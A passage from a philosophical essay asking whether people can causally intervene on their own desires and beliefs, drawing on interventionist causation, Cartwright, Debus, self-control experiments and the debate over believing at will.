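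Pearl wrote that if we include the whole universe in a causal model, "the manipulator and the manipulated lose their distinction", though the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that other philosophers contest this. A similar problem arises if we describe Ben's whole mind with a single variable, because nothing is left in Ben to intervene on it. To describe self-intervention, we need at least two variables inside him. These need not be two people. The worry that the controlling part would need a smaller controller inside it arises only if we picture that part as a little agent.

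### When one act changes several states

So far Ben's commitment has affected only his attention, apart from the coffee and the pride. But the philosopher Markus Eronen argues in *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions* (2020) that real psychological interventions are probably "fat-handed", meaning that they change several variables at once, as a fat finger hits two keys. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) formally defines a fat-hand intervention as one with more than one target.

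Treatments for mental illness often change several things at once. *Symptom heterogeneity in students with mild to severe depression symptomatology* recounts an earlier finding about an online course of cognitive behavioural therapy for adults with mild to moderate symptoms of depression. Compared with the usual care, the course was directly linked to larger reductions in poor concentration, guilt, tiredness and bad sleep. Those reductions were linked in turn to improvements in five other symptoms, including low mood and suicidal thoughts. The researchers inferred the split between direct and indirect effects from a statistical network, so it is less certain than the overall improvement. But if they are right, the therapy acted directly on four symptoms, and we can't tell from the treatment alone how much of the improvement in mood came from better sleep and how much from less guilt.

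*The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders* gives an example of an intervention that violates Woodward's conditions. Suppose we want to know whether medication stabilises a patient's mood, and we encourage the patient to take it by arranging a peer support group. The group may motivate the patient to take the pills, but it also provides company and things to do, which could improve their mood without any pills.

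The usual remedy is to hold the other variables fixed. Suppose Ben's commitment to avoid cookies lowers his attention to them from 0.9 to 0.3, but forbidding himself cookies also raises his craving from 3 to 9. The pull stays at 2.7, so anyone who measured only the pull would conclude that his commitment did nothing. If we could hold his craving at 3, we would see the pull fall to 0.9, but nobody knows how to hold a person's craving fixed.

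Researchers can do something similar with groups, because random assignment makes craving about equal on average in the people who make a commitment and the people who don't. Eronen (2018), in an earlier version of the paper under the same title, replies that findings about groups don't allow inferences about individuals. The worked example shows why. Suppose everyone in a group has a craving of 10, and half have steady commitment and half fading commitment. Commitment lowers the pull by 6 points for the steady half and by nothing for the rest. The average fall is 3 points, although no one's pull falls by that amount.

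It is also hard to find out what a psychological intervention changed. A paper that takes up Eronen's argument cites Chester and Lasko's review of how psychologists check their experimental manipulations. The review found that most manipulations had either no validation or only convergent measures. Convergent measures can confirm that the intended state changed, but not that other states stayed the same.

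What we call one state may sometimes be several. Eronen (2024), in *Causal complexity and psychological measurement*, points out that patients who report "impaired concentration" may mean that their minds go blank, that unwanted thoughts interrupt them or that they drift off the topic. These problems have different causes and effects, so a single score for impaired concentration doesn't measure any one thing. We can't work out how many states there are from statistics alone, because different causal structures can fit the same answers equally well. "Attention to the cookies" may also cover more than one state, since Ben could keep his eyes on the speaker for an hour while picturing the cookies in detail.

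Eronen's case is strong against confident claims about which mental state caused a change, especially in a single person's story like Jill's, but it is weaker against self-intervention. In 2018 he wrote that there were no conceptual tools for drawing causal conclusions from interventions that are both fat-handed and soft. Two years later he wrote, more cautiously, that it is not known how much we can learn from them. *Causal Component Analysis*, which concerns recovering hidden causal variables from data, includes results for fat-hand interventions, but these require several different interventions on the same group of variables. When no undisturbed data are available, one of the conditions requires n + 1 interventions for a group of n variables, so one resolution in one meeting falls far short.

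His objection also concerns what we can find out about mental causes, and he doesn't deny that they exist. In *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance*, Eronen argues that beliefs and desires are real causes in Woodward's sense, even if they are not brain states.

More importantly for Kendler and Woodward, a fat-handed intervention can still have an independent source. If Ben's commitment changes his attention, his pride and his coffee drinking at once, we don't know which of them reduced the pull. But if the commitment didn't come from his craving or the other causes of the pull, something in Ben still acted on his wanting from outside its usual causes. They infer independent capacities from this outside influence. The inference would fail only if the commitment and the craving were so entangled that neither could change without the other.

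### Cartwright's toaster

According to the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright, some systems are entangled in this way. Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, distinguishes two meanings of the term. The first is that another system could exist with all the same causal laws except those for one particular effect. The second, which she argues against, is that every effect in the existing system has its own private cause, so that it can take any value regardless of the values of the other effects. She calls simple systems of this second kind "epistemically convenient" because they are easy to experiment on. We vary the private cause of one variable, leave the other private causes alone and see what follows.

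Cartwright's counterexample is a toaster. Heat makes a sensor expand, which closes a circuit and releases a lever. The lever's movement moves the toast rack and breaks the circuit. The lever plainly causes the rack to move, but the rack is bolted to it, so while the toaster is intact, nothing can move the rack without moving the lever. Cartwright rejects the reply that the bolts are the rack's private cause, because it confuses the causes at work inside a toaster with the facts about its construction that make those causes work.

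She adds that if causation required modularity, it would be impossible to build a bomb that nobody can defuse. If someone sealed a bomb's mechanism so that no one could reach one step without disturbing the others, the requirement would imply that the steps did not cause one another. This is a convincing argument that causation does not require modularity.

So Kendler and Woodward can't infer that a mind is modular from the fact that mental states cause things. Jill's craving might cause her drug use in the way the lever moves the rack, with no way to intervene separately on anything in between. For some people, intense craving may bring fixed attention with it, in which case they can't intervene by looking away. But Cartwright's argument doesn't establish that minds are like toasters. Modularity has to be looked for in each person, at each connection, and Ben may have it between commitment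 and attention but not elsewhere.

Cartwright also helps with interventions that work by more than one route. In the linear systems she considers, where effects add up, the measured effect of a cause is its effect through the variable we care about plus its effect through other routes. If we know the second part, we can subtract it. Suppose Ben's commitment lowers the pull by 7 points, and we know from days when he drank coffee without making any resolution that the coffee lowers it by 1. Then the other 6 came through his attention. In her view, assuming that the other routes contribute zero takes just as much background knowledge as assuming that they contribute 1. This seems right, and it means that a fat-handed intervention can still be useful if we have measured its side effects.

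The dispute continued over a related principle, the causal Markov condition. It holds, roughly, that once we know a variable's direct causes, only its effects can give us more information about it. Daniel Hausman and Woodward had tried to derive this from the connection between causing things and manipulating them. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) conceded that Cartwright had exposed gaps in their argument. They rebuilt it, but were not persuaded by some of her criticisms. Cartwright (2006) replied in *From metaphysics to method* that their proof was invalid and that its premise was only that whatever passes a certain kind of test is a cause. Kendler and Woodward don't have to settle this, because they need some capacities to be separable in some people, not a general law about causes.

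Cartwright has also objected that interventionism confuses causation with one way of testing for it. Woodward answers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that causal claims are about what would happen under an intervention, whether or not anyone can carry it out. This answer defends the claim that Ben's attention affects the pull, but not the claim that Ben intervened on himself, which is true only if the intervention actually took place.

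### The holism of belief and desire

Beliefs and desires come in networks. If Ben, who is allergic to nuts, learns that the cookies contain them, he will stop wanting one, start worrying about the cake and perhaps think less of whoever ordered the food. According to holism, these connections also partly make each state the particular belief or desire it is, so nobody can change one and leave everything else as it was. John Campbell has raised a related difficulty. According to Kaiserman's *Interventionism and mental surgery* (2018), Campbell thinks the interventionist account needs amending before it can apply to psychology, because it requires interventions to be surgical.

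Holism is not a threat when it only means that a change in one attitude causes changes in others. If the news about the nuts changes Ben's belief, and the belief then changes his desire, the desire lies on the path from the intervention to the outcome, and Woodward's fourth condition allows such changes. Holism is more serious when attitudes are connected in meaning. A commitment to resist cookies makes little sense in someone who could never want one, so Ben's commitment and his craving are not entirely separate ideas. But this connection doesn't fix the variables in the model, which are how strong his craving is on a given day and whether he is committed on that day.

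An extreme holist could insist that the identity of every mental state depends on the exact condition of every other. That would rule out not only self-intervention but also ordinary explanations of what people do. When a professor announces a change of room, students go to the new room because they still want to attend the class and now believe it will be held there. If their wish to attend became a different wish each time they learned something, we could not explain why they turn up.

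A more moderate holism is probably true, and on this view two states are less independent the more closely they are connected. Ben's wish to be healthy and his belief that sugar is bad for him have many connections, so it would be hard to change one without disturbing the other. His appetite for sugar and a promise he made to his sister have far fewer, so the promise is a better candidate for acting on the appetite from outside.

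## Telling self-intervention from ordinary self-regulation

Ben's appetite for sugar would also fall if he ate cookies until he was full, without any promise to his sister. His body corrects its own hunger, and nobody would describe this as Ben intervening on himself. Living things regulate themselves this way all the time, and so do some machines, the simplest example being a thermostat.

### The heater and the dial

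Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees. When the room cools to 18, the heater starts, and when the room is back at 20, the heater stops. This is a feedback loop, because the temperature affects the heater and the heater affects the temperature. The room's departure from the target causes the correction. If someone then turns the dial from 20 to 22, the heater warms the room by the same means, but it starts because someone outside the loop changed the target, not because the room had departed from it.

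Turning a thermostat's dial can be an intervention on the temperature, but the heater switching on is not, because that depends on how cold it is, much as the fair-weather resolver's commitment depended on his craving.

Psychologists often define self-regulation in a way that fits the heater. *Assessing self-regulation strategies*, a paper about a questionnaire on how adolescents manage their eating, cites one theory on which people regulate themselves when they experience a gap between their current state and a desired one, and another on which they do so when an urge conflicts with a long-term goal. The second theory leaves more room for self-intervention, since a long-term goal may have causes that the urge doesn't share.

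Opening a window also changes the temperature from outside the loop, but the heater counteracts the change, and the room returns to 20 once someone shuts the window. Similarly, Jill might distract herself for an evening and find her craving just as strong the next morning. She would have intervened on her craving without changing the level it returns to.

### When another loop moves the dial

Whether something is regulation or intervention depends on which system we are describing. For example, many thermostats have a timer that turns the setting down at night, and we can correctly describe this either way. The timer intervenes on the temperature if we mean only the loop between heater and room, since it is outside that loop, but if we mean the whole heating system, the timer is one of its components and the system is regulating itself.

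Jill's resolution may belong to a separate loop of self-regulation. Perhaps, when her daughter walked in, she noticed a gap between the mother she was and the mother she meant to be, and quitting was a way to close it. She would then have been regulating herself as a mother, though she may also have been intervening on her craving.

The distinction still isn't arbitrary, because once we have chosen the state and listed the causes already acting on it, what the other loop responds to is a matter of fact. The timer responds to the clock. A device that turned the dial up whenever the room had been cold for an hour would only add a step to the old loop, because the temperature would still be driving the correction. Jill's resolution would be like that device if she made it only because her craving had become unbearable.

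A heating system with a timer therefore passes the causal test for one part intervening on another. But it does nothing deliberately, like the fire alarm that takes Ben's mind off the cookies.

### What Debus adds

In *Shaping Our Mental Lives*, Dorothea Debus (2016) describes Emma, who comes home feeling a little sad and puts on music that she knows will cheer her up. Debus calls this mental self-regulation, meaning that Emma is actively involved with an aspect of her own mental life and has a goal for it, in this case to feel more cheerful. Debus's term is much narrower than "self-regulation" in the broad sense, which also covers things that have no such goal, such as thermostats.

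She gives four conditions that Emma must meet:

1. Guidance: Emma can guide the development of her mood towards her goal.
2. Intervention: she can intervene in her mood as it develops, again with that goal.
3. Effective agency: she can act so as to bring about a change in her mood that would not have occurred otherwise.
4. Understanding: she understands some of the factors that affect her mood, how they affect it and how she could use them.

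All four concern what Emma is able to do. On an evening when her mood is already going the way she wants, she can do nothing and still count as actively involved, because she could act if it weren't.

The understanding may be theoretical. In Debus's example, a man in severe pain tries certain breathing exercises for the first time, having heard from a friend that they ease such pain. More often the understanding is practical, like knowing how to ride a bike, and a person may be unable to put it into words. Debus thinks that all healthy people past early childhood have some of this know-how and can improve it with practice.

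Her notion of intervention is weaker than Woodward's because it requires that the act make a difference but places no condition on what caused the act. Emma's sadness prompts her to put on the music, as the cold starts the heater. If she plays it whenever she is sad and never otherwise, she is correcting her mood within a feedback loop, however deliberately she does it. But if on some sad evenings she plays music because guests are coming, and on others she doesn't bother, then whether she plays it depends partly on something independent of her mood.

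Jill and Charles, by contrast, seem not to have reflected much. Jill's goal may have been only that her daughter should never see her like that again, and Charles's goal may have been only to do as his sister asked. Debus explicitly sets aside people whose goals don't concern their own mental lives. Kendler and Woodward's notion is purely causal, so it can still count both as self-intervention, provided that Jill's attachment to her child really weakened her craving and the sister's request changed how Charles thought of himself.

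The causal notion is the right one for the argument that the self has independent parts, because having a goal doesn't make the source of a change independent. But someone who changes her own desires the way an experimenter changes a variable also needs the goal. Emma may lack the independent source and Jill may lack the goal, so cases with both are probably much rarer than we would expect from either notion alone.

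### Why the ability is fragile

Debus also argues that our ability to regulate our own mental lives is fragile compared with our ability to control physical things around us. In her terms, an action is indirect if it affects its target by way of something else, and imprecise if the person can't predict and control the result in a suitably specific way. Catching a ball before it smashes a window is both direct and precise. Actions on one's own mental states are usually indirect, imprecise or both.

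Breathing exercises for pain are indirect, and so is thinking about going for a swim to lose the desire to watch television. Asking oneself where one left one's keys is imprecise, because it may or may not bring up the memory. Setting out to think harder about the death penalty has to be imprecise, because a person who could predict the conclusion would already hold it. Debus allows an exception for perception, since someone who holds her nose while crossing a freshly fertilised field knows exactly how this will change what she smells.

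Indirect actions have more steps that can go wrong, and imprecise ones give the person less control, so both fail more often. Debus considers an objection, which she credits to Joseph Raz, that our goals for our own minds are often imprecise too, and that precision is therefore unnecessary. She replies that an archer who only has to hit a large wall is still more likely to miss it blindfolded.

The reply shows that precision helps even when the goal is loose, but not that loose mental goals are harder to reach than exact physical ones. Emma wants only to feel better, and many different moods would satisfy her. Debus's comparison also depends on her choice of examples. She grants that baking bread is imprecise and that digging a hole with a mechanical digger is indirect, but she excludes both because they are complex. Overcoming a craving for cocaine is also complex, and it may be no more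 fragile than other complex tasks.

Even so, her distinction helps in judging particular cases. Self-intervention can be indirect, just as a radio's dial works through other parts, although every extra step can cause side effects. Imprecision is a more serious problem, because Campbell required a control variable to make specific and systematic differences, and asking oneself where the keys are doesn't do that.

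### Acting now and arranging things in advance

In Homer's story, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has the men tie him to the mast and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs them to let him go. Psychologists and philosophers call this sort of planning diachronic regulation, because it happens ahead of the temptation. Resisting a temptation while feeling it is called synchronic regulation.

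The rope stops Odysseus from acting on his desire but doesn't change the desire, so it is not an intervention on a mental state. The wax keeps the crew from hearing the song, so they never come to want what Odysseus wants. If he had plugged his own ears, he would have controlled his desire by arranging his surroundings. Roseann's convent could work in both ways. It puts some things out of her reach, as the rope does, and it removes sights and company that might stir her desires, as the wax does.

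In *Recomposing the Will*, Hall, Johansson and de Léon (2013) use the term "distributed motivation" for many milder arrangements, including lists, schedules, contracts with oneself, personal coaches and a tennis club whose high fees are wasted if one stays at home. Some of these devices bind a person and others only prompt her. A note on the fridge leaves her free to open the door, so whether the note works depends on what she cares about when she reads it.

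They also recall a device from a Philip K. Dick novel, a bedside organ on which people dial their moods. A man sets it at night so that he will wake up feeling industrious. His wife schedules three hours of depression, but she programs the organ to reset itself afterwards because depression might leave her with no wish to dial anything better. Real people face the same difficulty whenever the state they want to control can disable their means of controlling it.

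Hall and colleagues think people need such props partly because they know their own minds poorly. In one of their experiments, supermarket shoppers chose between two jams or two teas, and the researchers secretly switched the product. The shoppers detected fewer than half the switches, even though some pairs were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. This is a reason to be cautious about Jill's own account of why she stopped, but it casts little doubt on Emma's practical knowledge that music cheers her up.

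Vierkant (2014), in *Mental Muscles and the Extended Will*, denies that there is a principled difference between controlling one's mind by willpower and controlling it with external props. He imagines a man, Karl, who enjoys pictures of strangers suffering, is ashamed of it and can't will the enjoyment away, though a therapist could cure him. Karl says he isn't responsible for a feeling he can't control. Most of us would hold him responsible if he could suppress it by willpower. But Vierkant argues that willpower is itself an indirect way of managing one's mind, so if being able to use it is enough for responsibility, being able to use other indirect means, including going to the therapist, should be enough too.

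Vierkant seems right that directness doesn't matter, and Woodward's conditions don't mention it, but timing does matter. A plan that Odysseus makes before he hears the song can't be an effect of the desire the song produces, so planning ahead makes it fairly easy for the plan to be independent of the desire. For the same reason, planning ahead is weak evidence that he has independent parts. He might have an undivided mind that at noon wants to get home and at one o'clock wants to go to the Sirens. Kendler and Woodward would have a stronger case if the controlling capacity acted on the desire while it was present.

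### Does planning ahead count as self-control?

Many psychologists regard Odysseus as a model of self-control. Bridges, Bermúdez and Irving (2022), in *Will-powered*, suspect that such examples are misleading because people usually need willpower to carry out their plans. In Bahorsky (2022), *How Important Is Willpower to Breaking Your Bad Habits?*, Zachary Irving gives the example of deleting Facebook, which removes a temptation but takes a good deal of willpower for someone who loves Facebook.

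The researchers therefore varied planning and willpower separately. In four experiments described in Rutgers' *New Insights on the Significance of Willpower to Self-Control*, participants read short stories about a man called Mo, who was trying to avoid coffee, junk food, social media or socialising, and rated his self-control. They did not regard planning alone as self-control. When Mo both planned ahead and used willpower, only the willpower explained why they credited him with self-control.

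Another experiment adapted the story of Odysseus. Science News' *Most people say self-control is the same as willpower. Researchers disagree* reports that 86 people each read one of several versions online. In one version, Mo gives his cheddar to his roommate so that he won't eat it later. The next day he begs for it back and she refuses. In another, the roommate asks for the cheese to make a sandwich, and Mo hands it over despite a strong craving. Participants rated how much self-control Mo exercised to avoid eating cheese, from 1 (none) to 7 (a lot). They gave him high ratings when he handed it over despite his craving and low ratings when he begged for it back.

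These two versions differ in more than timing. Someone who begs for cheese is trying to give in, which might partly explain the low ratings. A version in which Mo gives the cheese away and then sleeps through the next day would better test planning on its own.

Other studies found that people hold a less strict view. In *What's inside is all that counts?*, Bermúdez and Murray report that people count strategies with outside support as self-control but consider them less typical of it. When participants suggested ways to handle a conflict of motives, they mostly proposed purely mental ones, which they also rated as more effective. In four experiments, *When more is less* (Gennara, Peetz and Milyavskaya, 2023) found that people judged characters who used strategies to have less self-control than characters who used willpower. This fits the view that planning shows less self-control better than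 the view that it shows none. Some of the disagreement between studies may come from the stories they used, because readers can easily assume that a character needed willpower to set up a plan.

People regulate themselves in more varied ways than what they call self-control. *Self-control in daily life* analysed 4,462 desires that participants reported over a week. In 89% of cases, participants used at least one strategy to resist, and many strategies, including simply inhibiting the desire, worked about equally well. *The skill of self-control* suggests that self-intervention and ordinary self-regulation are also connected because practice at resisting temptations teaches people enough about themselves to plan around those temptations.

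Surveys about a word can't tell us how minds are built, but the last experiment by Bridges and colleagues helps by identifying two moments when a planner may need willpower, when starting the plan and when following it through. At either moment, the person may still have the desire while something else in them acts against it. Roseann's entry into the convent would be better evidence for independent parts if she still wanted her old life when she walked in, or on the mornings when she could have left.

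### Eight cases

The table shows whether each person intervened, in the causal sense, on one of their own mental states, assuming the details of each story are accurate.

| Case | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A baker stops noticing the smell of bread after an hour (habituation) | Ordinary self-regulation | Continued exposure to the smell dulls the response to it |
| A walker calms down automatically after a fright | Ordinary self-regulation | The walker's departure from a resting state triggers the correction |
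| Emma plays music whenever she is sad, and only then | Ordinary self-regulation, though deliberate | Her sadness determines when she plays it |
| Ben turns his attention to the speaker because of a promise to his sister | Self-intervention | The promise weakens the pull of the cookies through his attention and doesn't depend on his craving |
| A customer leaves a bakery because she has promised to eat less sugar | Self-intervention through surroundings | The promise takes her away from the smell that was strengthening her desire |
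| A therapist's suggestion calms a patient | Intervention by someone else | The change starts with the therapist, though the patient might later use the same technique alone |
| Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast | No intervention on a mental state | The rope prevents the action and leaves the desire as it was |
| Roseann enters a convent | Possible self-intervention through surroundings | It counts only if convent life changed her desires and they had not already faded before she entered |

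## Judging claims to control one's own beliefs

If convent life changed Roseann, it may have changed what she believes as well as what she wants. Robert's idea of the man he was going to be is partly a belief about himself, and Charles may have stopped believing that he was a criminal. But beliefs are harder to change on purpose than moods. Emma can put on music to feel cheerful, and knowing why she put it on won't make her less cheerful. If she tried to feel cheerful by believing that she had won a prize, knowing why she was trying would make it harder to believe.

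The philosopher William Alston asked his readers to imagine being offered $500 million to believe that the United States is still a British colony. He thought nobody could collect the money just by deciding to believe it. Doxastic voluntarism is the view that we have voluntary control over at least some of our beliefs. *Evidence, Judgment, and Belief at Will* reports that most philosophers reject it but disagree widely about why it is false. Their reasons matter for judging self-intervention, because an unusual person might be able to believe at will if human minds merely happen to lack the ability, but nobody could if the nature of belief rules it out.

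### Williams's argument

In *Deciding to believe*, first published in 1970, the British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that the nature of belief makes it impossible to believe something at will. He compared believing with blushing. Most of us can't blush at will, but we can easily imagine someone who can, just as the rest of us can hold our breath. Williams thought we can't imagine someone who believes things at will, because beliefs aim at truth.

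*Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), a course handout, finds two arguments in the passage. One concerns the moment before the belief is formed. If I am about to produce a state in myself whether or not it matches the facts, I can hardly think of that state as a belief. The handout points out that the indifference to truth could belong either to the belief or to the decision to acquire it. Nobody can decide to hold a belief that is indifferent to truth. But a sick man might decide, for comfort and regardless of the truth, to believe that he will recover, and then hold that belief as true.

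The other argument concerns the moment after. Slightly simplified, it runs:

1. If I can believe at will, I must be able to know that I can.
2. To know this, I must be able to know of some particular belief I now hold that I acquired it at will.
3. If I acquired a belief at will, I acquired it regardless of whether it was true.
4. I can't hold a belief while knowing that I acquired it, and still hold it, regardless of whether it is true.
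5. So I can't believe at will.

Barbara Winters objected to line 1 because a person could have the ability to believe at will without realising it. Jonathan Bennett challenged line 2 by imagining a community, the Credamites, who occasionally will themselves to believe something and at once forget having done so. They do this only with beliefs for which they already have some evidence. Each Credamite knows that this happens in Credam, and even that it has happened to him, but he never knows it of a belief he still holds. The handout offers a simpler comparison with forgetting. I know that I can forget things, though I can't identify a particular fact that I have forgotten and still don't remember. Someone could object that we don't forget things on purpose, but this doesn't affect Bennett's example, because the Credamites do act on purpose.

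Winters's more modest claim seems right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024), she held that nobody can believe that they have a belief whose origin and continued existence are both unconnected to its truth. This allows for someone like Roseann, who might remember entering the convent to acquire faith and think she has since found good reasons for it.

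In *Self-Knowledge in "Deciding to Believe"*, Pieper (1997) traces Williams's second argument to the fact that factual beliefs can be based on evidence, and considers this argument less promising than the first.

Other philosophers look for voluntary belief where the evidence is unclear. Carl Ginet describes a juror who decides to believe that a defendant is guilty. Blake Roeber imagines someone walking towards a blurred road sign. He argues that at some point the evidence supports believing that the sign reads "Exit 15" exactly as well as it supports having no opinion, and the walker can choose between them. Alston argued that in such cases people either have no real choice or only decide to act as if the thing were true. Ginet's juror could vote to convict without being convinced. Even if Roeber is right, his walker has a choice only over a short stretch of road, and the example does not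 show that people can choose what to believe when their evidence clearly points one way.

Surveys don't settle whether people can simply decide what to believe. People often say that characters in stories choose their beliefs, but Nottelmann and colleagues found that they say so even when the character obviously acquired the belief by indirect means. Cusimano and Goodwin found that people think others have more voluntary control over their beliefs than they themselves have over their own. We should therefore be wary of our first impression that Robert or Charles simply decided what to believe.

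### Hieronymi's two kinds of control

In *Controlling Attitudes*, Pamela Hieronymi (2004) accepts Williams's conclusion but argues for it differently. She starts from the questions we can fairly put to a believer. If you believe that the butler did it, we can ask what shows that he did, and we can object if your belief conflicts with something else you believe. We can't ask this of someone who is only supposing it for the sake of argument. On her account, to believe something is to be committed to its truth in a way that makes you answerable to such questions.

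Hieronymi then distinguishes two kinds of reason for having a belief. The butler's desire for revenge bears on whether he did it. But suppose your life depends on testifying convincingly that he is innocent, and you are a terrible liar. You then have an excellent reason to want to believe he is innocent, though it has no bearing on whether he is. She calls reasons like the butler's motive constitutive, because being convinced by them amounts to believing. She calls reasons like saving your life extrinsic, because you can find them entirely convincing and still not believe.

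We can control our beliefs in two ways. One is evaluative control, which is changing a belief by settling the question it answers. Suppose you think the drive to the airport takes forty-five minutes, then learn that you have to leave at rush hour. You reconsider and conclude that it will take an hour. In concluding this, you already believe it, so there is no further step that could fail. Raising your arm is different, because you can decide to raise it and find that it has gone numb.

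Managerial control means acting on a belief as you would act on an object, such as a coffee cup. In one of Hieronymi's examples, you can't sleep because you are worrying about whether your friends got home through a storm, so you phone them. In Richard Feldman's simpler example, if you want to believe that the lights in your office are on, you can flip the switch.

To believe at will, you would have to believe for extrinsic reasons as directly as you act for practical ones. You can't do this by evaluative control, because you can't settle whether the butler is innocent with a reason that you think bears only on whether the belief would be useful. That reason can convince you that the belief would be good to have, or lead you to intend to acquire it, but neither is the belief that he is innocent.

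You can exercise managerial control for extrinsic reasons, but the voluntary action is then bringing yourself to believe. When you buy milk, your reasons for wanting milk also explain why you stand in the queue and hand over the money. When you take a pill to make yourself believe in the butler's innocence, your reasons for taking it explain only why the belief is worth having. If the pill works, you face the further question of whether he is innocent, which you didn't have to answer to swallow the pill. So the belief is a product of your action, not itself an action.

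It would make no difference if the process were instantaneous. Hieronymi (2009) writes in *Believing at Will* that someone who could make soup just by deciding to would find it easier than we do, but making soup would be no more voluntary for her than for us. In her view, the Credamites don't believe at will either, but bring themselves to believe very quickly.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that philosophers mean different things by "voluntary", so an argument that uses one meaning can't show that belief is involuntary in every sense. But Kendler and Woodward can accept Hieronymi's conclusion as it stands, because their account requires that people can change their beliefs from outside the beliefs' usual causes, which they can do without believing at will.

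### Why intentions are similar

Someone who intends to do something has settled the question of whether to do it, so intentions also make a person answerable. They too can be useful for reasons unrelated to the question they settle. Suppose a leader thinks that intending to retaliate would deter an attack but sees no reason to retaliate if the attack came anyway. Hieronymi argues that the leader can't form the intention merely by noticing that it would be useful. He would have to act on himself, for instance by rigging his bombs to explode at home if he doesn't launch them after an attack, which would give him a reason to launch them.

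The difference is easy to miss because a reason for having an intention is often a reason for acting too. If your boss wants you to intend to finish a job today but doesn't care about the job itself, you can decide to finish it in order to please her, which gives you the intention she wants.

Kieran Setiya objected that Hieronymi's argument proves too much, because it implies that nobody can voluntarily intend to form a belief. She replied that this is the right result. In *Intending, believing, and supposing at will*, Shepherd argues that we have good reason to think people sometimes intend at will, but not that they believe at will. On Shepherd's view, people often suppose things at will instead. The disagreement about intentions may be partly verbal, because Hieronymi grants that we can intend at will if this only means deciding to do something for reasons that favour doing it.

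Jill presumably formed her resolution in this ordinary way, by settling whether to quit. She didn't have to act on the resolution to have it. If she intervened on herself, she did so afterwards, when the resolution affected her craving. Merely wanting her family to think she had a firm resolution would not have given her one.

### Which kind is self-intervention?

Managerial control easily fits the causal definition. The person who flips the switch has a reason to change her belief, independent of the evidence about the lights, and her action changes the belief. The switch even meets Campbell's standard for a control variable, since its two positions reliably produce two different beliefs.

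The phone call gives less control. You can choose to make it but not what you will learn from it, and if nobody answers you will worry more. Hieronymi describes this as a division of labour in which the wish to sleep is a reason to investigate, but only what you find out can support a conclusion. The call may also fail Woodward's second condition. If the outcome is whether you fall asleep, hearing a friend's voice might soothe you whatever your friend says about the storm, so the call could affect your sleep in a way that doesn't depend on the belief.

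Planting a belief without evidence would be even messier. Santamaría Navarro argues that it would require altering many of the beliefs connected to it. A pill that made you believe your friends were safe would also have to deal with your memory of taking the pill and of the flooded road. Interventionists would call the pill "fat-handed", meaning that it directly changes more than its target. A phone call avoids most of this, because a belief acquired from evidence tends to fit the others you already have.

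Evaluative control fits the causal definition badly. An intervention needs a cause distinct from its effect, but on Hieronymi's account, settling that the drive takes an hour is the same thing as believing it. The news about rush hour does cause the change, but it is the kind of thing that normally changes such beliefs. Nothing in the driver seems to be acting on anything else in her, so it is more natural to say that she made up her mind.

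People can combine the two kinds of control. Brian Weatherson describes Mark, who sees a carton of orange juice in the fridge and concludes that there is juice, although he lives in a student house where people put empty cartons back. Suppose Mark has promised his housemates to be more careful with the shopping, so he picks up the carton and shakes it. The promise is not evidence about the juice, but it changes his belief by making him check. Reopening the question could therefore be self-intervention, even though Mark then answers it in the ordinary way. This is probably how people most often change their beliefs on purpose. It gives them limited control, because checking may confirm what they already believed, as it would if the carton were full.

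### Moran's worry about alienation

Richard Moran worried in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that a person who manages her own beliefs becomes alienated from them. In *Mental Agency and Attributionist (or "Real Self") Accounts of Moral Responsibility* (2011), Schmitt notes that Moran distinguishes managing a belief from exercising evaluative control over it in almost the same way as Hieronymi. Both hold that we can manage other people's beliefs as well as our own, by persuading or drugging them, but can exercise evaluative control only over our own. So someone who manages her own belief treats it much as she would treat someone else's.

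Moran gives the example of a woman in psychoanalysis. Her behaviour and her analyst's interpretations convince her that she believes someone close to her has betrayed her. But when she asks herself whether this person did betray her, she doesn't conclude that they did. She can report the belief as a fact about herself but can't endorse it as her view of what happened.

Charles would be in a similar position if he repeated "I'm not a criminal" every morning until it stuck, and could say only that the exercise had worked. But if he later looks at how he has been living and concludes that he isn't a criminal any more, he then holds the belief in the ordinary way, however it began. The person who phones her friends is never alienated, because she can accept the call as evidence that they are safe. So Moran's worry applies mainly to beliefs that would disappear if the person stopped managing them.

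The worry doesn't count against Kendler and Woodward's causal claim. If anything, a belief that someone can manage but can't vouch for is a fairly clear case of two capacities working separately. But the worry does suggest that such cases are poor examples of healthy self-control.

### Control without choice

Kearl (2023), in *Epistemic control without voluntarism*, argues that even beliefs people do not manage need not simply happen to them. He compares two people who each draw 99 black balls from an urn of 100. Tia becomes confident that the last ball is black because she believes that it is black if the first 99 were. Ham becomes equally confident because someone hits him on the head with a hammer at just the right angle. Only Ham's confidence simply happens to him, since Tia reaches hers by drawing a conclusion.

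For Kearl, the difference is that Tia's conditional belief, a belief of the form "q if p", guides her thinking. He calls this belief-level control and compares it with the way intentions guide actions. If Tia had held a different conditional belief, she would have reached a different conclusion. She needn't have chosen the conditional belief, just as we needn't choose all our intentions. Intentions respond to reasons for acting, and conditional beliefs respond to evidence. Kearl thinks sceptics about control over belief wrongly assume that all control must work through intentions.

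Sharon Ryan offers another reason to doubt that control requires being able to do otherwise on request. A driver who sees a mother and child by the road freely drives past them, although she couldn't bring herself to run them over for a million dollars. By the same reasoning, our beliefs may be free even though we can't believe something absurd for money.

Schmitt disagrees with this whole approach. She criticises Hieronymi for treating reasoning about what is true too much like reasoning about what to do, and argues that there is no stable middle ground between choosing a belief and being passive about it. But Tia and Ham seem different even though neither chose to believe anything, so Kearl appears to have found something in that middle ground.

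Kearl has not found a case of self-intervention. Tia's conditional belief causes her conclusion, so her mind contains at least two states, one of which affects the other. But the conditional belief is one of the conclusion's usual causes, not an independent source of change. Kearl's account may explain why Tia deserves credit for her conclusion without settling whether anything in her can act on her beliefs from outside.

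### Beliefs that contain commitment

Kendler and Woodward reply to Williams that their cases are different because they involve beliefs about oneself, morality and religion, which contain an element of commitment. Williams left room for this reply by setting aside religious and moral beliefs at the start of *Deciding to believe* and discussing plain factual ones, such as the belief that it is raining or that some substance is salt.

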